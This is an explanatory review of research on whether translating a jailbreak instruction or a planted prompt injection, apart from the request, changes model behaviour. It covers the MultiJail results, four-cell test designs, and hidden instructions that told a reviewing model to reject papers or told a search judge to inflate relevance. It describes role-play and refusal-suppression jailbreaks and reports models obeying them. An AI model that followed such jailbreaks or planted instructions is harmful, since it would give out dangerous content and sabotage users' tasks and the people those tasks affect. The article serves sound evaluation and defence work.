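# Does the language of a jailbreak instruction change what a language model does, and how should this be tested?

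## What is the language of a jailbreak instruction, and why separate it from the request?

A large language model that answers questions in a chat, such as ChatGPT or Claude, normally declines to help someone build a weapon or stalk a neighbour. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get that help anyway. Many jailbreaks have two parts. The *jailbreak instruction* is meant to make the model set aside its refusals, and the *request* specifies the content or action the user wants. The two parts can be in different languages, such as an English instruction with a Swahili request, or the reverse. Most multilingual safety tests translate the whole prompt and compare the result with the English original, so they cannot isolate the effect of the instruction's language.

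### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, from which it learns many languages but no particular habit of refusing. It learns to refuse later, in post-training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. When the ratings are based on human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes it as central to how the chat models of 2023 learned to tell safe requests from unsafe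 ones.

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. A model trained this way is very sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same facts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces a related fault, the refusal of harmless questions, to the stock refusal sentence in the training examples. That sentence teaches models to rely on surface cues, so they can mistake a question about where to shoot a good photo for one about shooting someone. If wording matters this much, changing the language could matter too, since it replaces nearly every word.

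OpenAI changed its training target with GPT-5. The scoring model now gives each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. An answer with seriously harmful content gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a general, non-operational answer to a delicate question can get a substantial one. A current model may therefore respond without either refusing or giving anything harmful, so a tester who counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will overcount.

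The method used to train a model to refuse can also change how it computes a refusal internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* after training three small open models (two of them from 2024) to refuse by three different methods. A result about instruction language in one model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

Much of the material for this training is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were English only.

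### The instruction and the request

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. They sort hand-written jailbreaks into two families. The first sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. It includes role-play, which gives the model a persona at odds with its rules, and refusal suppression, which tells the model not to decline. The second puts the prompt into a form that the model can process but that its safety training may not have covered, such as a cipher or a less common language.

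A role-play instruction in Zulu belongs to both families, and it is not obvious whether the combination makes the jailbreak more or less likely to work. The unfamiliar language may help the instruction get past the model's refusal training, but it may also make the instruction less effective if the model follows Zulu instructions less reliably than English ones.

Under the official definition, a harmful question in Zulu counts as a jailbreak if the asker chose Zulu to get past the model's refusals, even with no instruction attached. This can mislead readers of this literature, because many studies of "multilingual jailbreaking" test only such questions. Their results are evidence about the language of requests but not about the language of jailbreak instructions.

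Some jailbreaks can't be separated into an instruction and a request. A cipher transforms the request itself, and a persuasive framing may run through every sentence of it. The effect of instruction language is easiest to isolate with a *template*, a reusable jailbreak instruction into which an attacker can insert any request. A tester can translate the template once and leave the requests unchanged.

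A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, to divert the model from its task. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection. The person who plants the instruction is usually not the person using the model, so the two may well write in different languages.

### What the tests count

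The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Some papers call it the unsafe rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a notation that makes the two parts of the prompt visible. Take $n$ harmful requests $P_1, \dots, P_n$. A transformation $\tau$ turns each into an attack, the model $L$ answers, and a *judge* $J$ (a person, a program or another model) returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

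$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big)$$

When the jailbreak is a template, $\tau$ adds the same instruction to every request $P_i$. The instruction language then depends on $\tau$, and the request language on $P_i$.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. If Spanish instructions are tested on one set of requests and English instructions on another, a difference in ASR can't be attributed to instruction language. And if the judge grades Spanish answers less accurately than English ones, the comparison partly reflects the judge's errors.

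A third possible outcome is an *invalid response*, in which the model neither refuses nor helps but produces incoherent text, answers a different question, or only translates the prompt. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which tested models of the 2024 generation such as GPT-4o mini, found fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu but also more gibberish and unrelated text. The lower ASR in these languages may therefore come more from invalid responses than from refusals. Refusals and harmful answers may not add up to 100% even in widely spoken languages. In one condition of *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which mixed English, Spanish and Chinese, the judge labelled 84.7% of answers as refusals and 11.6% as unsafe, so at least 3.7% were neither.

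### Four languages in one exchange

Take a harmless case. A bookshop runs a chat assistant, and its *system prompt*, the standing text that the shop places ahead of every conversation, forbids the assistant to give away the endings of detective novels. A customer writes a role-play instruction that casts the assistant as a character free of that rule, and then asks who the murderer is in a certain novel. The assistant replies. That makes four pieces of text, and each can change language while the others stay in English:

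| What changes | System prompt | Jailbreak instruction | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | English | English | English | English |
| The shop's rules | Spanish | English | English | English |
| The role-play text | English | Spanish | English | English |
| The question about the murderer | English | English | Spanish | English |
| The assistant's reply | English | English | English | Spanish |

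A tester controls the first three directly, but the model determines the *response language*, sometimes unexpectedly. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, records a Punjabi prompt that drew an answer in Telugu. A tester can note the response language afterwards or ask for a particular one, but asking changes the prompt. When *IndicSafeEval* added a sentence telling the model always to reply in English, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 68.89% to 82.22%. The paper attributes the rise to the English replies, but the added sentence was also in English, so the test both changed the response language and added an English instruction to the prompt.

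The same problem can arise with jailbreak instructions. If the bookshop's customer switches the role-play text to Spanish, the assistant may start replying in Spanish, and part of any change in its behaviour may come from replying in Spanish.

### Two cells out of four

A test can hold the system prompt fixed and record the response language. The instruction and the request can then each be in English or another language X, which gives four combinations, labelled here with the instruction's language first.

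| | Request in English | Request in X |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction in English** | EE: the usual English test | EX: an English template with translated requests |
| **Instruction in X** | XE: a translated template with English requests | XX: the whole prompt in translation |

A test that translates the whole prompt compares EE with XX. Suppose it finds an ASR of 20% in EE and 30% in XX. The invented figures below all fit that finding, and they tell quite different stories:

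| What happened | EE | EX | XE | XX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request's language matters | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Only the instruction's language matters | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| A request in X helps the attack, an instruction in X hinders it | 20% | 45% | 5% | 30% |
| Neither matters unless both change | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The arithmetic is general. Writing $p$ for the ASR in a cell,

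$$p_{XX} - p_{EE} = (p_{XE} - p_{EE}) + (p_{EX} - p_{EE}) + I, \qquad I = p_{XX} - p_{XE} - p_{EX} + p_{EE}$$

The first bracket is the effect of translating only the instruction, and the second is the effect of translating only the request. $I$ is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of translating one part depends on the language of the other. Translating the whole prompt measures only the sum of these three terms. Finding no difference between EE and XX doesn't rule out an effect of either translation, because an increase from one can cancel a decrease from the other. Recovering every term requires a *factorial design*, which tests all four combinations of instruction and request language.

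*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested every combination except a translated instruction with an English request (XE). Comparing its results for English instructions (EX) and translated instructions (XX) still isolates the effect of the instruction's language when the request is translated.

Recent evidence suggests that a model's refusals can depend on which part of a prompt is in a foreign language. Zhou and colleagues kept the system prompt and the sentence frame in English and translated either the phrase that asks for something ("write a script") or the description of the harmful act. Both versions contained the same two languages. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the asking phrase was in Spanish than when the harmful description was, while for GPT-5.4-mini the gap stayed within 2 points. The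 Mistral result comes from an exploratory extension of the study. The description is also longer than the asking phrase, so the amount of foreign text may explain part of the gap. Both translated parts belong to the request, and the prompts contained no jailbreak instruction, so the experiment can't replace the four-cell test, though it gives a reason to run it.

### What X stands for

The answer may differ between Spanish and Swahili, and researchers usually describe that difference in terms of resources. A *high-resource* language has a lot of text in the data on which developers train models, and a *low-resource* language has little. English is the extreme case, used by 49.5% of websites, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (figures for 15 August 2026). Deng and colleagues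 classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. They counted a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this rule, although it has about 285 million speakers.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of "low-resource". The most common criterion was data, but others included the number of speakers and experts, the state of language tools, political history, and a community's say over its own technology. A study that reports an effect "in low-resource languages" should therefore name the languages and the criterion used to classify them.

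### Who needs the answer

The question matters to testers partly because translation costs money. For each language, a template needs one translation, while 300 requests need 300, plus speakers to check them. If the instruction's language makes little difference, testers can keep the English template and spend the money on the requests. If it makes a large difference, testing only English templates may miss the most effective attacks, or overstate the danger from attackers who write everything in their own language.

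Developers of filters, the separate programs that screen prompts before the model sees them, must decide which combinations of languages to cover. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector for 11 languages, whose developers made training examples by translating English prompts. If every example in such a collection is in a single language, the filter is not trained on mixed prompts, such as an English template wrapped around a Thai request. Whether mixed examples are worth adding depends on how often models comply with such prompts.

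Developers with users in many languages have to decide what safety data to collect. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that claims to cover a dozen or more languages often prove false when someone checks a single language. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites earlier findings that safeguards weaken sharply on low-resource and mixed-language input. The remedy depends on whether the weakness comes from the language of the request or that of the jailbreak instruction. Ordinary Bengali speakers don't write jailbreak instructions, but if writing the request in Bengali makes harmful answers more common, they may get such answers by accident, and the model needs more Bengali questions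 in its safety training. If harmful answers become more common only when the instruction is in Bengali, attackers benefit, and the training data should include Bengali jailbreak templates.

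## What happens when only the instruction is translated?

In March 2023 the AI researcher Jim Fan (2023) reported on Twitter that he had translated a role-play instruction for Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and left the rest of the prompt in English. The English version had failed, but the translated instruction worked in three of the four languages he tried, all except Japanese. This evidence is anecdotal, because Fan demonstrated the effect on a single question, published no counts, and used a live product that Microsoft could change at any time. He also called the pattern "pretty random".

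Later that year, Deng and colleagues ran a proper test on what were then OpenAI's leading models. Those models are now outdated, but the experiment is still the clearest published evidence on whether the language of a jailbreak instruction matters.

### The MultiJail experiment

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 315 harmful requests in English. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 300 from Anthropic's records of people trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages: three high-resource (Italian, Vietnamese and Chinese), three medium-resource (Thai, Korean and Arabic) and three low-resource (Swahili, Javanese and Bengali). A separate group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

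The researchers sent the requests to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT) and GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word, so repeated runs give much the same answer. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. The "safe" label covered refusals and any other answer without harmful content.

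In a pilot with 15 requests in 30 languages, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human judges (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the pilot prompts had no jailbreak instruction, so this figure is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 graded answers written in character.

For the jailbreak condition, the researchers took the template with the most votes on a public sharing site, a role-play instruction combined with explicit orders. They left it in English and attached it to every request. The attack success rates (ASRs) were:

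| Model and condition | English requests | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Average of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no instruction | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% | 10.19% |
| ChatGPT, English instruction | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% | 80.92% |
| GPT-4, no instruction | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% | 5.96% |
| GPT-4, English instruction | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% | 40.71% |

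Without a jailbreak instruction, the request's language mattered a great deal. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 2 of the 315 English requests, but to 28.25% of the Bengali ones. With the English instruction attached, most of the differences among the nine languages disappeared. Eight of them had ASRs between 80.00% and 83.49%, and only Javanese, at 71.43%, fell slightly below English. (An attacker free to try every language would have obtained at least one harmful answer to 99.37% of the requests.)

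Deng and colleagues then translated the jailbreak instruction into each of the nine languages with Google Translate and paired each version with the requests in the same language. ChatGPT's average ASR fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. The fall was largest in the low-resource languages and smallest in the high-resource ones.

The change is large, with about 630 fewer harmful answers out of 2,835 (315 requests in each of nine languages). The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, some of which showed it how to refuse harmful requests. This lowered the ASR of the English instruction to 60.00%, so translating the instruction weakened the attack about as much as a small round of multilingual safety training did.

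### Two effects in opposite directions

In the notation for the four combinations, with the instruction's language first, ChatGPT's results are 72.06% for EE, 80.92% for EX and 58.66% for XX. The change from EE to XX splits into two steps:

$$\underbrace{58.66 - 72.06}_{-13.40} = \underbrace{(80.92 - 72.06)}_{\text{translate the request: } +8.86} + \underbrace{(58.66 - 80.92)}_{\text{then the instruction: } -22.26}$$

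The most successful combination was an English instruction with a non-English request. A tester who translated whole prompts would not have tried it, would have seen only the drop of 13.40 points, and might have concluded that this jailbreak was less dangerous outside English. An attacker can easily produce this combination by copying a template from an English-language website and writing the request in any other language.

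The fall of 22.26 points is better measured than the rise of 8.86 points. The English figure used to calculate the rise rests on 315 answers, so sampling error alone could move it by about 5 points in either direction. The rise appears in eight languages, but these aren't eight independent confirmations because all the comparisons use the same English baseline. GPT-4's rise of 12.46 points is better evidence. The fall compares 2,835 answers with 2,835 others to the same requests, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that size, though its cause is in doubt.

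### The missing fourth cell

Deng and colleagues left out XE, the translated instruction with an English request, so the 22.26-point fall they reported applies only to requests that are already in another language.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. The calculation above translates the request first. If the tester translates the instruction first, the route from EE to XX runs through XE, and the two steps may come out quite differently. Write $q$ for the unknown ASR in XE. Translating the instruction first changes the ASR by $q - 72.06$, and translating the request afterwards changes it by $58.66 - q$. The interaction is

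$$I = 58.66 - q - 80.92 + 72.06 = 49.80 - q$$

Every value of $q$ in this table is invented, and every one is compatible with the three published figures:

| ASR in XE ($q$) | Translate the instruction first | Then translate the request | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.00% | +12.94 | −26.34 | −35.20 |
| 72.06% | 0 | −13.40 | −22.26 |
| 49.80% | −22.26 | +8.86 | 0 |
| 30.00% | −42.06 | +28.66 | +19.80 |

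In the top row, translating the instruction helps an attacker who writes requests in English but hinders one who writes them in Thai or Swahili. The two effects are the same in either order only in the third row. Anyone who reports "minus 22 points for the instruction" as a general result is assuming, without evidence, that the third row is correct.

Fan's observation belongs in this missing cell because he translated the instruction and kept the question in English. It gives some support to the top row, but it comes from a different product and only a few attempts, so it is little more than a reason to run the test.

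### How far to trust the fall

When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction, they changed its language and probably also how well it was written. A person wrote the English template and software produced the other nine versions, whereas people translated all the requests. EX and XX therefore differ in whether the instruction is an original text or a machine translation, as well as in its language.

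Machine translation did not weaken the attack when the researchers tested requests without a jailbreak instruction. The average ASR was 11.15% for machine-translated requests and 10.19% for human-translated ones. But most of the requests are short, and a clumsy translation of a short question can still make clear what the user wants. A role-play template is a long set of rules about who is speaking and how the character must behave, and one badly translated rule might make it fail.

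Later evidence suggests that translation quality matters, but it is hard to interpret. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found a correlation of 0.87 between translation quality and the success of automated jailbreaks over several turns. Quality was scored by a program that compares texts by meaning. Translation software tends to be poor in the same languages that chat models know poorly, so the correlation could come from the translations or from the models' knowledge of the language. When human testers replaced the automated attacks, the share of harmful answers in Afrikaans rose from 69.35% to 89.39%, a gain of 20 points. The gain in English, where nothing needed translating, was 15 points. So most of the Afrikaans gain probably came from the testers' skill in conversation, and perhaps 5 points came from better language. Better language could have a larger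 effect in languages that translation software handles worse than Afrikaans.

It is also unclear whether the answers that stopped being harmful became refusals or invalid responses. With the English instruction, 17.60% of ChatGPT's answers to non-English requests were safe and 1.48% were invalid. With the translated instruction, the two categories together must account for 41.34%, but Deng and colleagues give the breakdown only for the English instruction. If the safe share had stayed the same, invalid responses would have risen to almost 24%.

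Such a large rise is less likely because, without a jailbreak instruction, only 2.89% of ChatGPT's answers in the nine languages were invalid, though the figure reached 11.43% in Javanese. But the fall was steepest in the languages where invalid responses were most common, and a long translated instruction is harder to follow than a short question. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) describes such answers from a model of the same period. GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases, wrote nonsense, mistook a computer script for a theatre script, or only translated the prompt into English.

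This can badly distort a comparison when a model is weaker. Deng and colleagues also put the plain requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which gave invalid answers to 44.44% of the Thai requests and harmful answers to 1.59%. A table that listed only ASRs would make Llama 2 look very safe in Thai.

It matters whether the answers became refusals or nonsense, because a refusal means that safety training worked. Deng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT instead failed to understand the instruction. If so, the ASR was lower only because ChatGPT's Swahili or Javanese was poor, and a later model that knows those languages better could lose the protection.

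The test is also limited because the 22-point fall comes from one template and one model, and the paper reports no matching figure for GPT-4. A short instruction that only tells the model not to refuse might keep more of its effect when translated than an elaborate role-play would.

### English templates around other languages

Other researchers have kept the jailbreak instruction in English and varied only the language of the requests. Their results are relevant to the first step of the decomposition, the rise of 8.86 points, but can't test the second step.

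Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, started with 30 questions about committing crimes, all of which ChatGPT refused in English. They machine-translated the questions into 121 languages. They also made versions that mixed a second language with English, and versions that asked for an answer in a different language from the question. People then labelled the answers in three rounds. The researchers took 300 refused questions from each of the three groups and put them inside English jailbreak templates.

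| Type of question | Harmful answers, all questions without a template | Harmful answers, 300 refused questions with an English template | Unintelligible or irrelevant, without | Unintelligible or irrelevant, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 5.07% | 25.67% | 36.86% | 7.67% |
| Mixed languages | 3.21% | 20.00% | 12.91% | 3.00% |
| Answer in another language | 1.61% | 17.67% | 36.70% | 4.00% |

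Puttaparthi and colleagues conclude that English templates make harmful answers more common and help ChatGPT understand the questions. The first conclusion is sound, though their comparison understates the increase. They use a baseline of 5.07% harmful answers, but they chose the 300 questions because ChatGPT had refused them, so the harmful share in that sample started at zero.

The same selection undermines the second conclusion. The sample excluded questions that had drawn unintelligible answers, so its share of unintelligible answers also started at zero. With the template, that share rose to 7.67% for the single-language questions. The rate appears to fall from 36.86% because the "without" column includes questions in languages that ChatGPT barely understood, while the sample leaves out many of those questions. To show whether English text around a question helps a model follow it, researchers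 would need to test the same questions with and without the template, including the ones ChatGPT had misunderstood.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reused MultiJail's English role-play instruction from 2023 in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. It was one of several jailbreaks they used to test which of a model's internal parameters it needs to write harmful answers. They combined it with requests in the same nine languages, this time machine-translated. Their results for the unaltered models, all from 2024, partly replicate the step from EE to EX. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how willing and specific it was, so the scores can't be compared directly with Deng and colleagues' percentages.

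| Model, with the English instruction | English requests | Average of the nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Translating the request strengthened the attack on both Qwen models, as it had on ChatGPT and GPT-4. On Llama it made almost no difference on average, but results varied widely by language, from 0.09 in Bengali to 0.36 in Chinese. Even with the same template, whether translation strengthens or weakens the attack therefore seems to depend on the model and the language.

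Qwen2.5-14B also had a lower score for English requests with the jailbreak instruction (0.04) than without it (0.09). By 2024 this template had been public for at least a year, and developers may have trained their models to resist it. If they did so mostly in English, a translated copy might now work better than the original, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found. Orgad and colleagues never translated the instruction, so their data can't show whether a translated copy works better.

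### Models of 2025 and 2026

No clear repeat of the 2023 instruction test on a model from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The most likely candidate is *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages. It includes a separate test in which the "wrapper" and the "core" of a prompt, roughly the jailbreak instruction and the request, can be in different languages. Its prompts were written directly in each language, which avoids the machine-translated instruction that complicates the 2023 result. A design like this can fill all four cells, including XE, as long as the core stays the same while the wrapper changes language.

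For a complete set of four cells on recent models, the nearest relative is the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues translated the asking phrase and the harmful description separately. Its figures show how much the missing cell can add. These are the shares of unsafe answers to 190 requests, with Spanish as the other language:

| Model | Both parts in English | Only the asking phrase in Spanish | Only the harmful description in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
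|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The first and last columns show only that Spanish roughly doubled Mistral's unsafe answers and tripled Gemini's. The middle columns show that nearly all of that rise came from translating the harmful description. Translating the asking phrase alone added half a percentage point for each model. The interaction, calculated as before, is 0.0 points for Gemini and −1.5 for Mistral, so the order in which the two parts are translated hardly matters for these models. For DeepSeek it is −4.3 points, which Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. With 190 requests, the individual percentages are rough (Mistral's 11.1% could plausibly be between 7% and 16%), and GPT-5.4-mini gave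 too few unsafe answers to compare.

An asking phrase is a poor substitute for a jailbreak instruction, though. It names a kind of help, such as writing a script, in a few words, while a jailbreak instruction can be several hundred words long and has to change how the model treats everything that follows.

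## Does the language of an instruction hidden in a document matter?

A prompt injection gives a cleaner test of instruction language than a jailbreak. A tester can keep the user's task (such as summarising an email) and the rest of the document the same, translate only the planted instruction, and check whether the model still does the task. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) measures the effect of hidden instructions in general in the same way, by comparing the same models' reviews of the same papers with and without a hidden instruction.

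Scoring also depends less on how well a judge reads each language, because a tester can plant an instruction to do something a program can check, such as give a particular score or call a particular function.

The drawback is that an injection test measures something slightly different from a jailbreak test. A jailbreak instruction has to overcome the model's refusals, whereas a planted instruction has to override the user's task, which may involve nothing harmful. Researchers built XIH-Bench to study conflicts between instructions in different languages. The results bear on jailbreaks mainly because both attacks depend on the model following an instruction in the language being tested.

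Some multilingual injection tests lose this advantage by translating the surrounding text too. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, translated whole files of task guidance, including the planted instruction, into Spanish or Japanese. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of an agent test in which tools returned malicious text. One model passed 84% of the English tests on leaking information and 56% of the Chinese ones. But agents also missed tool calls in Chinese, so the gap may partly reflect weaker performance on the task itself.

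In real attacks, the injection is often in a different language from the page. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most of which a commercial browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of cases the injection and its page had no language in common, and the usual mismatch was an English injection on a non-English page. The true share could be different, because the real-world pages were included only if a classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged them, and either may be better at detecting English injections.

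### Hidden instructions to a reviewer

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) ran the most direct test in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*. They took 484 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and made four altered copies of each to go with the original. Each copy had an instruction in white text at the bottom of the first page, telling the reviewer to reject the paper and score it low. They wrote the instruction in English for one copy and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic for the others.

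The reviewer was Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It received the first 6,000 characters of text extracted from each PDF and had to return only a score out of 10 and one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. For paper $i$ and instruction language $\ell$, the effect on the score is

$$\Delta S_i^{(\ell)} = S_i^{(\ell)} - S_i^{\text{base}}$$

where $S_i^{\text{base}}$ is the score of the same paper without an injection. Each paper therefore serves as its own comparison.

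| Instruction language | Mean change in score | Decision changed | Decision became harsher | Accept to non-accept | Accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

The last two columns are shares of all 484 papers, and Llama 3 accepted only a little over half of them before the instruction was added. Nearly all of those papers lost their acceptance when the instruction was in English, Japanese or Chinese. The three languages differ mainly in how severe the new verdict was. Of the papers that lost their acceptance, all fell to strong reject with the English instruction, but fewer than half did with the Chinese one.

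About 10% of decisions changed under the Chinese instruction without becoming harsher. In those cases, Llama 3 either gave a more lenient decision or switched between the two borderline labels, which the researchers treat as equal. The instruction was meant to produce neither change, so counting every changed decision slightly overstates how often the Chinese attack worked.

These figures don't justify ranking the languages. The 484 papers give a precise measure of how one Chinese sentence affected one model, but not of how a different Chinese translation would have affected it. A phrase for "low" might suggest a 3 in one language and a 1 in another. Theocharopoulos and colleagues also tested each language only against the originals, not against the other languages.

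Hidden instructions in English do not always have such a large effect either. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an English instruction to review favourably raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The comparison is loose because that instruction pushed scores upwards, where they had less room to move.

### Why did the Arabic instruction fail?

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers do most post-training in English. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the model never received a readable Arabic sentence. The researchers don't report checking whether the text was extracted correctly from the PDF. Arabic runs from right to left and joins its letters, so software could have reversed or scrambled it. A bad translation would have had a similar effect.

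The 6,000-character limit is probably not the cause. The English instruction was in the same place and changed 99.6% of decisions, so the model must almost always have received that part of the page.

Under the Arabic instruction, 37.0% of decisions changed. (The paper defines this figure as a share of decisions, although its table heading refers to scores.) Llama 3 ran at temperature 0, so identical text should have produced identical decisions. The inserted Arabic must therefore have altered the model's input for many papers, but it could have done so as garbled characters rather than as a readable instruction.

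The changes also went in both directions. Decisions became harsher for 19.8% of papers and changed without becoming harsher for another 17.2%, which looks more like a random disturbance than obedience. The mean change of −0.05 does not show this, or that roughly a third of the papers Llama 3 had accepted lost their acceptance.

Comparing only against the original paper mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of adding any text. A harmless Arabic sentence in the same position would have helped separate the two. If that sentence also changed about 37% of decisions, the instruction's meaning probably had no effect. If it changed very few, Llama 3 was reacting to the instruction, though erratically.

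Two other studies include checks that would have narrowed the possible explanations further. In one, Chen and colleagues converted each web page into the forms that browsing agents read, and used a model to confirm that the injection was still in every one. If it was missing from any of them, they moved it and tried again, and they discarded the page after three failures.

In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, Madhusudhanan (2026) checked whether Sarvam-105B could follow the target instruction at all by giving it the instruction through a trusted channel as well as inside untrusted text. The model obeyed the trusted version in 23 of 24 cases across English, Tamil and Tanglish (a mixture of Tamil and English). The injected version succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. These counts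 are too small to rank the languages, and the whole scenario changed language, not just the instruction. But the trusted results make it unlikely that the model resisted Tamil injections simply because it couldn't read Tamil. The same check on Llama 3 would have required only one extra prompt, with the Arabic sentence in the user's message.

### Instructions to a search judge

Arabic instructions can work on other models. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge how well a passage answers a search query. Companies and researchers use such judgments to evaluate search engines, so whoever writes a passage has a motive to inflate them. The queries and passages came from a standard 2022 test collection in which people had already rated each passage's relevance.

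The researchers inserted two kinds of text in eight languages, an instruction meant to raise the rating and the wording of the query, which makes a passage look relevant without instructing the model. They tested two open models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and measured how often the model rated a passage as more relevant than the human assessors had (the false-positive rate).

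| Language of inserted text | GPT-OSS, instruction | GPT-OSS, query wording | Qwen3, instruction | Qwen3, query wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 27% | 54% | 38% |
| Russian | 38% | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 31% | 54% | 36% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| Arabic | 25% | 28% | 50% | 35% |
| Thai | 22% | 30% | 43% | 35% |
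| Irish | 21% | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The effect on GPT-OSS depended heavily on the language of the instruction. English raised the model's false-positive rate by 47 points and Russian by 16, while no other language raised it by more than 6. Many more languages affected Qwen3, and the Russian instruction raised its rate more than the English one did. Arabic raised the rate by 24 points on Qwen3 and 3 on GPT-OSS, so Arabic instructions are not harmless in general, whatever their effect on Llama 3.

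The query wording is a useful comparison because it also puts foreign text into the passage. It isn't neutral, since it bears on relevance, but its effect varied far less by language than that of the instructions. On GPT-OSS, false-positive rates ranged from 25% to 31% for the query wording and from 18% to 69% for the instructions. Both models could evidently make some use of foreign words in a passage, but for GPT-OSS, an instruction in Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai, Irish or Swahili had less effect than repeating the query in that language.

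Instructions in Irish and Swahili had the least effect on both models. This fits the idea that an instruction can work only if the model processes its language well, but two languages are weak evidence for a general rule about low-resource languages.

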